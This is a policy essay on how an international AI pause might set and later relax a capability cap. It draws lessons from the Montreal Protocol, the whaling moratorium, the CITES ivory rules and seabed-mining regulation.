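A capability ceiling like the one in Plan A needs both a measure of capability and a rule for raising the ceiling. Two governments can't raise the ceiling at the same rate unless they agree on what they are measuring.

One candidate for measuring a ceiling on capability is perplexity, a long-established measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the actual next word at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, if a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the ceiling would be a minimum permitted perplexity, which governments could lower in steps to allow more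 capable models.

A limit on perplexity would capture at least part of the improvement from better training methods, which a cap on computation would not. Perplexity is also a single number that an inspector with access to the model could calculate in an afternoon.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and labs could get around the limit. A lab that had reached it could keep building more capable systems by moving its computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The lab could also deliberately train a model to predict the test passages badly.

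These are faults in the measure, so governments could still agree on a procedure first and choose the measure later. There is a good case for doing so, because if a treaty named perplexity and labs found a way around that measure, the parties would have to negotiate a new treaty unless they had already agreed how to replace it.

A procedure is easier to accept when nobody knows whom it will favor. A limit on perplexity would favor a lab that is unusually good at reinforcement learning, and each lab will know more about which measure suits it as models approach the limit. The United States and China already know a good deal about their relative positions, which is one reason they would struggle to agree on a procedure for Plan A.

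Governments would have to decide who chooses the measure, what evidence is enough to replace it, and which limit applies while they argue. Otherwise, a government whose labs benefit from a loophole in the old measure could keep that measure in place by disputing every replacement.

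## Ozone treaties, where later rulemaking worked

Governments began protecting the ozone layer by agreeing on a procedure. The layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and in the early 1970s scientists began to warn that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that serves the ozone treaties. They wrote nearly all the rules that achieved this after signing the first treaty.

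### From a research treaty to binding cuts

That treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed states to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) also required them to control activities "should it be found" that these were likely to damage the ozone layer. The treaty set no limits or dates and didn't say who would make the finding. It created a conference of the parties that could adopt protocols, which are further treaties that bind only the states that join them.

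Two months later, British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. Consumption could not exceed 80% of that level from July 1993, or 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used very little could wait ten years longer.

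The parties could cancel the 50% cut only by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. An earlier negotiating draft, published by the Ozone Secretariat, would have required only half of consumption. Under the final text, adopting a further cut also took two-thirds of the votes but only half of consumption, so it was harder to cancel the planned cut than to add a new one. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, requires both governments to agree either to raise the cap or to lower it permanently. Negotiators who worried more about resuming too early than too late could copy the ozone rule and set a higher threshold for raising the cap than for lowering it.

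### How the parties change a limit

Article 2(9) of the Protocol lets the parties change the schedule for a chemical that is already on its list. They call such a change an adjustment, and it works as follows:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess the limits, using reports from panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
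3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may vote.
4. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it, and it binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

Governments thus gave up some control over future rules, but within narrow limits. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under a separate procedure in the Vienna Convention, annexes on scientific, technical and administrative matters apply to every party that doesn't object within six months. MIRI's draft, by contrast, leaves unclear whether a state that stays silent is bound.

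A cap on training computation would suit the adjustment procedure well, because the parties would only need to change a number. A new training method that got around the cap would be more like a new chemical. If the treaty listed the methods it covered, the parties might have to wait for ratifications before they could restrict a new one.

Under the 1987 voting rule, an adjustment needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption. If 45 of 60 parties had voted for a cut but accounted for only 40% of consumption, the cut would have failed. The large users could therefore join together to block a change, while most developing countries had little influence.

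The parties replaced the consumption test in 1990 (Ozone Secretariat, *The London Amendment (1990)*). An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Suppose 60 parties vote, 40 of them developing countries. If 36 developing countries and nine of the 20 others vote in favor, the proposal has 75% of the votes but fails because nine isn't a majority of 20.

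Either rule would work differently for AI. If votes depended on computing power, a country with more than half of the world's total could block any change alone. If the leading AI powers formed one group and all other countries formed another, the first group might contain only the United States and China. A majority of that group would require both countries, so each would keep the veto it has under MIRI's draft. The other countries would gain a veto as a group.

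In practice, the parties have always reached consensus. In 2025 and 2026 they disagreed about who should represent Eastern Europe on a committee, and a vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They settled the matter without one. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged agreement, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise, but with no votes on record, nobody can tell how much it mattered.

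### The 1990 adjustment

The first assessment was due in 1990, and expert panels were at work before then. The evidence had become much stronger since the signing. Aircraft measurements had linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine from CFCs. Even with the cuts agreed in 1987, atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising.

On June 29, 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment in London based on the panels' assessments. They brought the 50% cut in CFC consumption forward from July 1998 to January 1995, added a cut to 15% of the 1986 level in 1997, and required consumption to reach zero in 2000. The adjustment entered into force on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The complete phase-out, which replaced a halving of CFC use, thus became binding on every party a little over eight months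 after its adoption. In 1992 the parties brought the end date forward again, to 1996.

The London Amendment, which the parties adopted at the same meeting, took much longer to enter into force. It added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and took effect on August 10, 1992. By July 1993, 65 states had ratified it, according to a United Nations handbook. The latest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). If the parties to an AI pause had to ratify each new resumption rule, they could wait years for the last few governments, which might include a leading AI power.

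### Methyl bromide and permission to continue

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers have used to kill pests in soil before planting, and it also destroys ozone. The parties brought it under the Protocol in 1992. They later agreed that developed countries would stop using it in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. (Quarantine treatments were exempt altogether.)

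Growers who want an exemption apply to their own government, which can nominate the use. A committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, one of the Protocol's expert bodies, then checks whether there is a workable alternative, whether existing stocks could meet the need, and whether the country is researching replacements. The "onus remains on the nominating Party" to supply the evidence, according to a draft handbook from the Ozone Secretariat. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller one or nothing. The parties make the final decision, though a US court later declined to enforce such decisions as American law. In the United States each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

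The panel gives the amounts in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). For developed countries, they were:

| Year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 100% |

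Developing countries asked for 505 tonnes in 2015, the first year they needed exemptions, and received 333.

The system looked weak at first. More than half of the 2005 total went to the United States, whose exemption equaled 37% of its 1991 consumption. Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) complained that American use would go up in the year it was supposed to end. But American growers used 7,170 tonnes under the exemption, about a quarter less than the 9,553 the parties had allowed.

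The test about existing stocks also seems to have had little effect. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the exemption for all of 2005. The panel points out that stocks are privately owned and may not be available to the growers who need them. A government could therefore truthfully report a shortage among its growers while other companies in the country had plenty.

Chemical companies said at the time that they couldn't foresee effective substitutes for every use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Requests still fell almost to zero. For 2025 the panel received only one, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil in June 2025, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*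 (2025). The official figures may miss some use, because the panel thinks unreported stocks could amount to around 1,000 tonnes.

An AI pause could borrow this procedure. A developer who wanted to train above the cap would apply through its government, explain why smaller models wouldn't be enough, and receive permission for one training run. Independent experts would check the application, and the applicant would bear the burden of proof. MIRI's draft also allows exceptions, but under the ozone procedure each exception is temporary and must meet published criteria.

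Under an AI pause, however, the number of exemption applications would probably rise rather than fall. Growers needed less methyl bromide each year because they found other ways to kill pests, but developers would need larger exemptions each year to keep improving their models. Growers also used up the gas, whereas a developer could keep running and copying a model long after the exemption had expired.

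### Which explanations for success apply to AI

Substitutes were probably the most important reason the ozone treaties succeeded. A company that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, and a chemical company could sell the replacement. Some replacements, the HFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, which is why the parties needed the Kigali Amendment. AI developers under a cap could still sell smaller models and build better products with them. But smaller models wouldn't give many companies and governments what they want from a larger training run, which is a system more capable than their rivals have.

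CFC production was also concentrated in a few chemical companies, so governments had few plants to watch. This applies to AI to some extent, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. It applies less to models, because anyone with a copy of an openly published model can modify it.

The Protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them. Under the London Amendment, a state that refuses to accept the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so ignoring an amendment restricts its trade. In 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one group of chemicals. If the United States and China both joined an AI pause,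 they and their partners could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. This would put pressure on smaller countries but would do much less to keep the United States or China in the agreement.

Money helped bring in developing countries. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays agreed extra costs of compliance. The London Amendment acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this support. By their 2015 deadline, these countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses of methyl bromide, largely through projects funded by the Multilateral Fund, individual donor countries and their own governments.

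In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. In May the expert panel had estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, but donors argued that this estimate was based on the maximum use allowed instead of actual use. An AI fund could pay for computing services or safety testing that smaller countries would otherwise lack. Compensating a great power for a lost military or commercial lead would be much harder, and even estimating the sum would be difficult.

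Scientists could measure the ozone hole every year and trace it to particular chemicals. That made it much easier to establish whether CFCs were dangerous, though governments could still disagree about costs. There is no comparable measurement of how close AI is to escaping human control. A serious incident might persuade governments to act, but they could also blame it on one careless company and leave the general limits unchanged.

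Measurements of the atmosphere can also be used to check what governments report. At the November meeting, the parties discussed evidence that the air contains more of the gas HFC-23 than their reported emissions can explain. They know the reports are missing something, but still don't know the full reason. Power use or heat might reveal a hidden AI data center, but neither would show how many operations went into a single model.

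The greatest difference for an AI pause is the direction of the changes. The ozone parties added restrictions as their panels studied the damage from chemicals already in use, while Finke's plan would start with a pause and loosen it later.

The parties also never had to decide when CFCs had become safe again, because hardly anyone wanted them back once there were substitutes. The 1987 text let the parties take a chemical off the list or cancel the 50% cut, but they moved that cut to an earlier date. The methyl bromide exemptions came closest to relaxing a ban, but they let growers continue an old practice for a while without any judgment that the gas had stopped being dangerous.

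The ozone parties' willingness to be bound by majority votes is weak evidence that governments would accept such votes on resuming AI development. Those parties risked having to pay for CFC substitutes sooner than they wanted if they lost a vote. A government outvoted on raising an AI cap would have to live with systems it considered dangerous, built in countries it couldn't control.

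## Whaling and ivory bans whose replacement rules were never adopted

Unlike the ozone parties, the International Whaling Commission had to decide when a banned activity could resume. Its member governments voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s, partly because they didn't know how many whales hunters could safely take. The commission's scientists worked out an answer within about ten years, and the commission accepted it in 1994 but has never put it into effect.

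### What governments agreed in 1982

The International Whaling Commission keeps its binding rules in a Schedule to the 1946 whaling convention, and changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast. The ban passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, and became paragraph 10(e), which sets commercial catch limits at zero. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* states that the ban would be "kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission also had to assess how the ban had affected whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". It had to consider other limits but did not have to adopt any. The zero limits have no end date, so they remain until three quarters of the votes cast favor changing them.

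Governments had at least two reasons for the ban, as the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains. They couldn't agree on catch limits because the scientific information was too uncertain, and they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Only the first reason appears in paragraph 10(e).

*The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects statements from the negotiations to show that the ban was temporary. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain called the measure a temporary interruption in 1982. But Britain had also said in 1979 that whaling should resume only if methods of killing improved. Whale counts could not satisfy that condition, so some of the later dispute was already apparent before the vote.

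The convention lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting before the deadline. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did so. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept whaling under scientific permits, which the convention allows each government to issue to its own whalers.

### A formula for safe catches

The commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating catch limits. Its core is an algorithm that needs only two kinds of data, the number of whales caught each year and estimates of how many are alive. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, describe how it works. The algorithm reconstructs the history of a whale population with this equation:

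Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − Cₜ + 1.4184 μ Pₜ (1 − (Pₜ/P₀)²)

Here Pₜ is the number of whales at the start of year t, Cₜ is that year's catch, P₀ is the number before whaling began, and μ measures how fast the population can grow. Growth slows as the population approaches P₀.

Let P be the number of whales now and D the current population as a share of its original size, P₀. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. Above that level, the limit is 3μ(D − 0.54)P. For example, if there are 100,000 whales and μ is 0.02, whalers may take 1,560 a year when the population is at 80% of its original size and 360 when it is at 60%.

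Scientists don't know μ or D exactly, so the algorithm calculates how likely each possible catch limit is to be the right one. It then sets the limit at about the 41st percentile of that distribution, slightly below the median. It also gives survey results only a sixteenth of their normal statistical weight, so that one high estimate can't raise the limit very much.

The catch limit is zero if there is at least a 41% chance that the population is at or below the 54% level. Before any survey, the algorithm treats every value of D from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which puts that chance at 54%, so whalers can't catch anything until someone produces evidence that the population is large enough. A resumption rule for AI could likewise keep a cap at C until test results make it sufficiently likely that 10C is safe.

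The committee tested several candidate procedures on simulated whale populations before choosing one in 1991. Because scientists know the true number of whales in a simulation, they can feed a procedure faulty surveys and catch records, use it to set catch limits for many years, and see whether the population collapses. Morishita notes that the chosen procedure allows for large errors in past catch reports and for environmental disasters that kill many whales. He also cites a committee member who thought that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if governments held them to the same standard.

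Simulations can test a procedure only against problems scientists think to include. But biologists understand how whale populations grow well enough to simulate them usefully. Nobody could yet use simulations to test a rule for raising an AI cap, because no one has built a realistic simulation of AI systems.

### From the formula to the full scheme

In 1992 the commission accepted a draft of the procedure. The scientists finished it the following year and unanimously recommended it, but at a meeting in Kyoto the commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as chair of the scientific committee, asking in his letter what the point of such a committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt". According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, Hammond said the commission's reasons were political and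 stressed that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the ban.

In a letter to The Independent, printed as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission. The reader had a point about the limits of the committee's expertise, since scientists could calculate how many whales hunters could take without depleting a stock, but governments had to decide whether to allow any hunting. However, Hammond also complained that some governments had quoted his committee out of context to make a political refusal look scientific.

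The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in 1994, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) states that nobody should put it into effect until "all aspects" of a wider scheme are in the Schedule. This Revised Management Scheme would add inspectors, observers and a way to keep total catches within the limits. There was good reason for these checks, because the procedure relies on catch records and would be of little use if whalers falsified them. The commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report many of its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales.

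Governments then negotiated over the scheme for 12 years. In 2004 the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package that would limit resumed whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. Most boats would carry inspectors or observers, and DNA records would be used to trace whale meat. Some governments thought the package was a good basis for further work, while others found its controls too weak or objected to linking it to ending the ban.

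A year later, the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) listed 15 issues, all of which still had unresolved policy questions. The extra meetings had added options for most parts of the scheme. Governments disagreed about who should pay, how to punish violations, whether to include scientific whaling, and even whether to vote on the scheme as a whole or paragraph by paragraph.

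Norway's "blue box" shows how a technical solution could fail to settle an argument. The device recorded a boat's position and detected when its crew fired a harpoon or hauled in a whale. It cost less than £8,500 per boat and would have replaced full-time inspectors, who cost the Norwegian government about 6 million kroner a year. Britain, Australia and others objected that the device wouldn't record how long each whale took to die. It could help show that whalers had kept to their catch limit, but those governments also wanted proof that the killing was humane.

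The parties also distrusted each other over whether to lift the ban or adopt the new controls first. Once the ban was lifted, a whaling government could lodge an objection to the controls and hunt without them, while opponents of whaling could keep the ban even after the controls were adopted. Britain suggested that quotas last three years and then automatically return to zero. That would have made resumption easier to reverse, but whaling governments would have needed another three-quarters majority for every renewal.

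Japan put forward a scheme in 2005 that would also have lifted the ban, and lost. In 2006 the working group declared an impasse and stopped collective work. The vote in 1982 and Japan's two main attempts to restart whaling went as follows:

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favor, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| 2005 | Adopt a management scheme and lift the ban | 23 | 29 | 44% |
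| 2018 | Allow some whaling and ease the voting rule | 27 | 41 | 40% |

### The failed compromise and Japan's departure

In 2010 the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year truce. Paragraph 10(e) would stay in the Schedule, but Japan, Norway and Iceland could hunt under the commission's control if they caught substantially fewer whales than before. Catch limits and international trade were the hardest points to settle, according to the International Whaling Commission (2010), and governments failed to agree.

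Morishita, who had represented Japan in the earlier talks, argues that opponents of whaling chose to let more whales die. He thinks their governments feared voters and campaigners who would see any approved hunt as the end of the ban. This seems plausible, and such a choice needn't be dishonest, since a government whose voters consider whaling wrong may find it easier to condemn a large hunt than to authorize a smaller one. Governments in an AI pause could face a similar choice between approving some training runs they can inspect and condemning others they can't.

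Japan made its last major attempt in 2018, when it proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and an easier way to change the Schedule. The proposal didn't get even a simple majority, and at the same meeting a majority endorsed a declaration reaffirming the ban. Japan left the commission in mid-2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but it gave up its Antarctic hunt. It calculates its catch limits with a version of the commission's own procedure that uses a less cautious setting. The commission itself has never used the procedure to allow any whaling.

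The ban has survived Japan's departure. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. It came off the agenda on the last day (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The scientists still review the catch procedure regularly in case the commission ever decides to allow commercial whaling again, according to an International Whaling Commission page about one of these reviews.

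### Why the deadlock lasted

Opponents of the whaling ban needed three quarters of the votes to change the Schedule, so if all 89 current members voted, 23 could block a change. Under MIRI's draft treaty for AI, a single government could do the same.

The choice of default would have mattered even if governments' views had stayed the same. Suppose governments in 1982 had set the catch limits to zero only until 1990, so that renewing the ban required three quarters of the votes. If the votes in 2005 and 2018 are a fair guide, supporters of the ban would have lost with 56% and 60%, and whaling would have resumed without the new controls. In each case a minority could have kept the default against a majority, as the earlier model of defaults suggests.

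The high threshold has also stopped opponents of whaling from adding some restrictions. They created a sanctuary around Antarctica in 1994, but their proposal for another in the South Atlantic has failed repeatedly, most recently in Hobart. Neither camp has had the votes to write the rules it wants, so the existing ban continues.

New evidence can end a deadlock like this only if it changes what governments want, and for some governments it couldn't. Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities and considers protecting whales a global responsibility, according to the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*. A paper published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a growing concern that commercial whaling is inherently cruel and no longer meets any human need, and mentions the idea that whales belong to all humanity. A government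 that holds these views can accept all the scientists' figures and still vote for a catch limit of zero.

Other governments might have allowed some whaling under strict enough controls. The talks mixed them with governments that wanted a permanent ban, and the two groups were hard to tell apart because both could ask for another observer or a better DNA register. No set of controls would have satisfied the governments that wanted a permanent ban. Whaling governments couldn't know how many votes a concession would gain, so they had little reason to make major ones.

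Both camps tried to win by getting more friendly countries to vote. Any state can join the commission by notifying the United States government. In 2006, a declaration calling the ban no longer necessary passed by a single vote. It had no legal force, because only a three-quarters majority can change the Schedule. MercoPress (2006) reports that both camps urged friendly nations to pay their dues and vote, and planned to encourage new members to join. Under an AI pause with equal votes and open membership, the United States and China would have strong reasons to do the same.

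Governments that wanted to hunt also had ways around the ban, which probably made the deadlock easier to tolerate. Norway relied on its objection to the ban. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, according to WWF (2007). Japan used scientific permits for three decades before it left the commission. None of them had to win a vote to hunt, and none hunted enough to ruin the ban for everyone else. A leading AI power that exempted itself from a pause could defeat the agreement's purpose with one training run, and it would be unlikely to wait decades to do so.

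### Bad faith or a change of purpose

Morishita believes that opponents of whaling broke the bargain of 1982. He reads paragraph 10(e) as a temporary halt in which scientists assess the stocks and governments then set new limits. The scientists did the assessments, but he says that whenever whaling countries accepted a condition for resuming, their opponents thought of another. The 1946 convention also supports his view, because one of its stated aims is the "orderly development of the whaling industry".

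Opponents said instead that whaling countries had resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Some told the working group in 2005 that they opposed commercial whaling but had every right to take part in the talks, so that any future whaling would at least meet the best international standards. In their view, governments are free to change their minds and to express this by voting under the convention. The convention also refers to protecting whales for future generations, an aim that members could come to value more than the industry.

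The second view is legally stronger. A duty to consider new limits doesn't oblige anyone to vote for them, and Morishita's summary nearly equates the two. But given the words about scientific advice, whaling governments could reasonably have expected more than a review that some members would never allow to succeed. Governments can act within their rights and still give others good reason to refuse similar promises in the future. China or the United States might well cite the whaling ban if the other asked it to stop AI development now and trust a later review.

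It is hard to establish whether the change of purpose protected whales. Humpback populations have grown by about 10% a year in several areas, but the commission had already classified humpback, blue and right whales as protected before the ban took effect. Its catch limits for fin and sei whales in the Southern Hemisphere were also already zero, so the ban there mainly stopped minke whaling, which had been limited to 7,072 whales a year. The ban's supporters can reply that rules for individual species hadn't stopped the Soviet Union from secretly killing protected whales, and that it is easier to notice a forbidden fleet than to check what a permitted one catches. This is probably the best practical argument for the ban, and it would apply equally to a general halt in AI training.

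A temporary ban can also become harder to lift when other institutions rely on it. In 2000 Japan asked the parties to CITES, the convention that regulates trade in endangered species, to loosen the restrictions on Antarctic minke whales. According to Morishita, the CITES Secretariat found that these whales didn't meet the biological criteria for the strictest category, but still recommended refusing the request because the whaling commission had kept its ban.

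### The ivory mechanism

CITES also left the rules for resuming ivory trade to be decided later. In 2007, African governments disagreed bitterly over whether to allow more sales, then settled on a compromise, according to an article published by Save the Elephants, a conservation group. Southern African countries could make a single sale of ivory to China and Japan, which took place in 2008, and nobody would propose new sales until at least 2017. Meanwhile, the CITES Standing Committee would design a procedure for deciding on future trade. The wording appears in CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for a process of trade in ivory* (2016), a proposal by Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe.

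The committee was supposed to present a procedure by the 2013 conference but had none ready, so the parties moved the deadline to 2016, as CITES's *Decision-making mechanism for authorizing ivory trade* (2016) records. By then, poachers had killed large numbers of elephants, and many African governments had turned against any trade. At the 2016 conference in Johannesburg, the chair of the session warned that the mandate "will die" without an extension, according to Africa Geographic. The parties refused to extend it and rejected the procedure that the three southern African governments wanted.

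The whaling scientists had finished their formula, so it was clear that the remaining disagreement was about values and enforcement. The parties to the ivory ban never agreed on how to decide whether to allow sales. Opponents of trade didn't have to argue that a particular sale would harm elephants, because without a procedure there was no sale to discuss. They may have been right to refuse to agree to a procedure, since a promise of future sales could have encouraged poachers to stockpile ivory. But the governments that accepted the pause in 2007 never got the rules they had been promised.

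They did get the 2008 ivory sale, the only part of the bargain that the others couldn't later withhold. A government asked to join an AI pause before the resumption rules exist could likewise demand something at the start, such as access to chips or a share of computing services.

The ivory deadline also worked differently from the one in Finke's plan, under which the cap lapses. When CITES missed its deadline, work on a procedure ended and the trade ban stayed in force, so governments that preferred the ban had no reason to help finish on time.

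## Seabed mining and the risk of capture

When governments missed their deadline for an ivory procedure, the trade ban continued. Seabed mining law also sets a deadline for writing rules, but some governments argue that missing it lets mining start without the rules. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 member states, has to write them. It gets much of its knowledge of the deep sea from the companies and agencies that hope to mine there, and critics accuse it of serving them. But one of those companies complains that some member states are stalling to prevent mining.

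The main target of seabed mining is polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody has mined them commercially.

### An authority that did not exist yet

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982, declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind. States that joined accepted that nobody could mine there without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which came into being only when the Convention took effect in November 1994. The Convention did specify who would decide. According to the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4*, a Council of 36 states would adopt the mining rules, and a Legal and Technical Commission of experts would draft them and review each application.

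The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. The Reagan administration objected that companies would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, and that governments would have to help pay for its first mine. It also objected to the limits on seabed production, which were meant to protect mines on land, and to a rule that would let three quarters of the parties change the system for everyone some years after mining began. That rule matters most for an AI pause, because the United States would have been accepting terms that a later majority could choose.

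Negotiators removed these provisions in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), less than four months before the Authority was established. They also reserved a Council seat for the state that then had the largest economy, the United States. The US Senate has never approved the Convention, but Italy won a Council seat in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

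The industrial states therefore got better terms by staying out. They lost little by waiting, since seabed mining wasn't yet profitable. A leading AI power could try the same tactic by staying out of a pause, and it could keep building more capable systems while the others rewrote the terms.

### Rules need consensus, permits do not

The Authority can approve a mine much more easily than it can adopt rules for mining:

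| Decision | Who takes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt mining rules | Council | No formal objection from any member |
| Recommend an application | Commission | A majority of the experts voting |
| Reject a recommended application | Council | Two thirds of the votes, with a majority in each of four chambers |

If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, a recommended application counts as approved.

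Three of the chambers have only four members each, and one of these represents the states that have invested most in seabed mining. If two of its members support an application, the chamber has no majority against it, and the application succeeds even if the other 34 Council members want to reject it. The commission had 41 members in July 2026, so 21 experts and two governments could in principle approve a mine. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either government's inspectors can stop a large training run.

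A company that wanted to influence the Authority would therefore have good reason to focus on the commission. An AI pause could have the same weakness if the parties needed consensus to write the resumption rules but let a technical committee grant exceptions that only a large majority could overturn.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

The 1994 Agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application. It would have to rely on any rules it had provisionally adopted, or on the general norms of the Convention and the Agreement.

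In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. The two years ended on July 9, 2023, with no rules in place. During 2023 the Council took the view that nobody should mine commercially until the rules existed. That year it also set a new target of 2025, which it missed too.

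Governments disagree about what the Council must do if it receives an application. On one reading, it has to approve, and "provisionally" means only that the terms may change once the rules exist. On another, a duty to consider an application includes the power to reject it, especially if nobody can show that the mine would meet the Convention's requirement for effective environmental protection. The second reading seems more reasonable to me as policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "and provisionally approve".

 

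The ambiguity makes compromise harder. In the earlier example, state A wanted a strictness of 8 and state B wanted 3. Suppose A believes that the ban continues without an agreement, while B believes that restrictions lapse. A then accepts only 6 to 10 and B only 0 to 6, so 6 is the only possible deal. If A wanted 9, it would accept nothing below 8, and no deal would be possible. Each side holds out because it expects the default to favor it if talks fail. Negotiators of an AI pause should therefore state the default in words that both sides read the same way.

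The Authority had received no application to mine by July 2026, so the Council has never had to choose between the interpretations. It adopted its first rules for exploration in 2000 but is still negotiating its rules for mining. In July 2025 it finished a second reading of all 107 draft regulations, but the text was still full of brackets marking disputed wording, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*.

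A year later, delegates made progress on test mining and on how to tell which state really controls a mining company. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about how to price environmental damage and how to share the proceeds of mining. Talks will continue in 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), and the Council has scheduled meetings for March and July.

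### A permit from Washington

In March 2025, near the end of a Council meeting, delegates learned that The Metals Company planned to stop waiting and apply, through its American subsidiary TMC USA, for permission to mine under US law. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. On April 24, President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and TMC USA applied within days.

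NOAA published the company's combined application for exploration and mining in August 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Conservation groups sued on September 30, saying the agency had withheld studies and other documents the public was entitled to see. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had cleared an early step in the same process by June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

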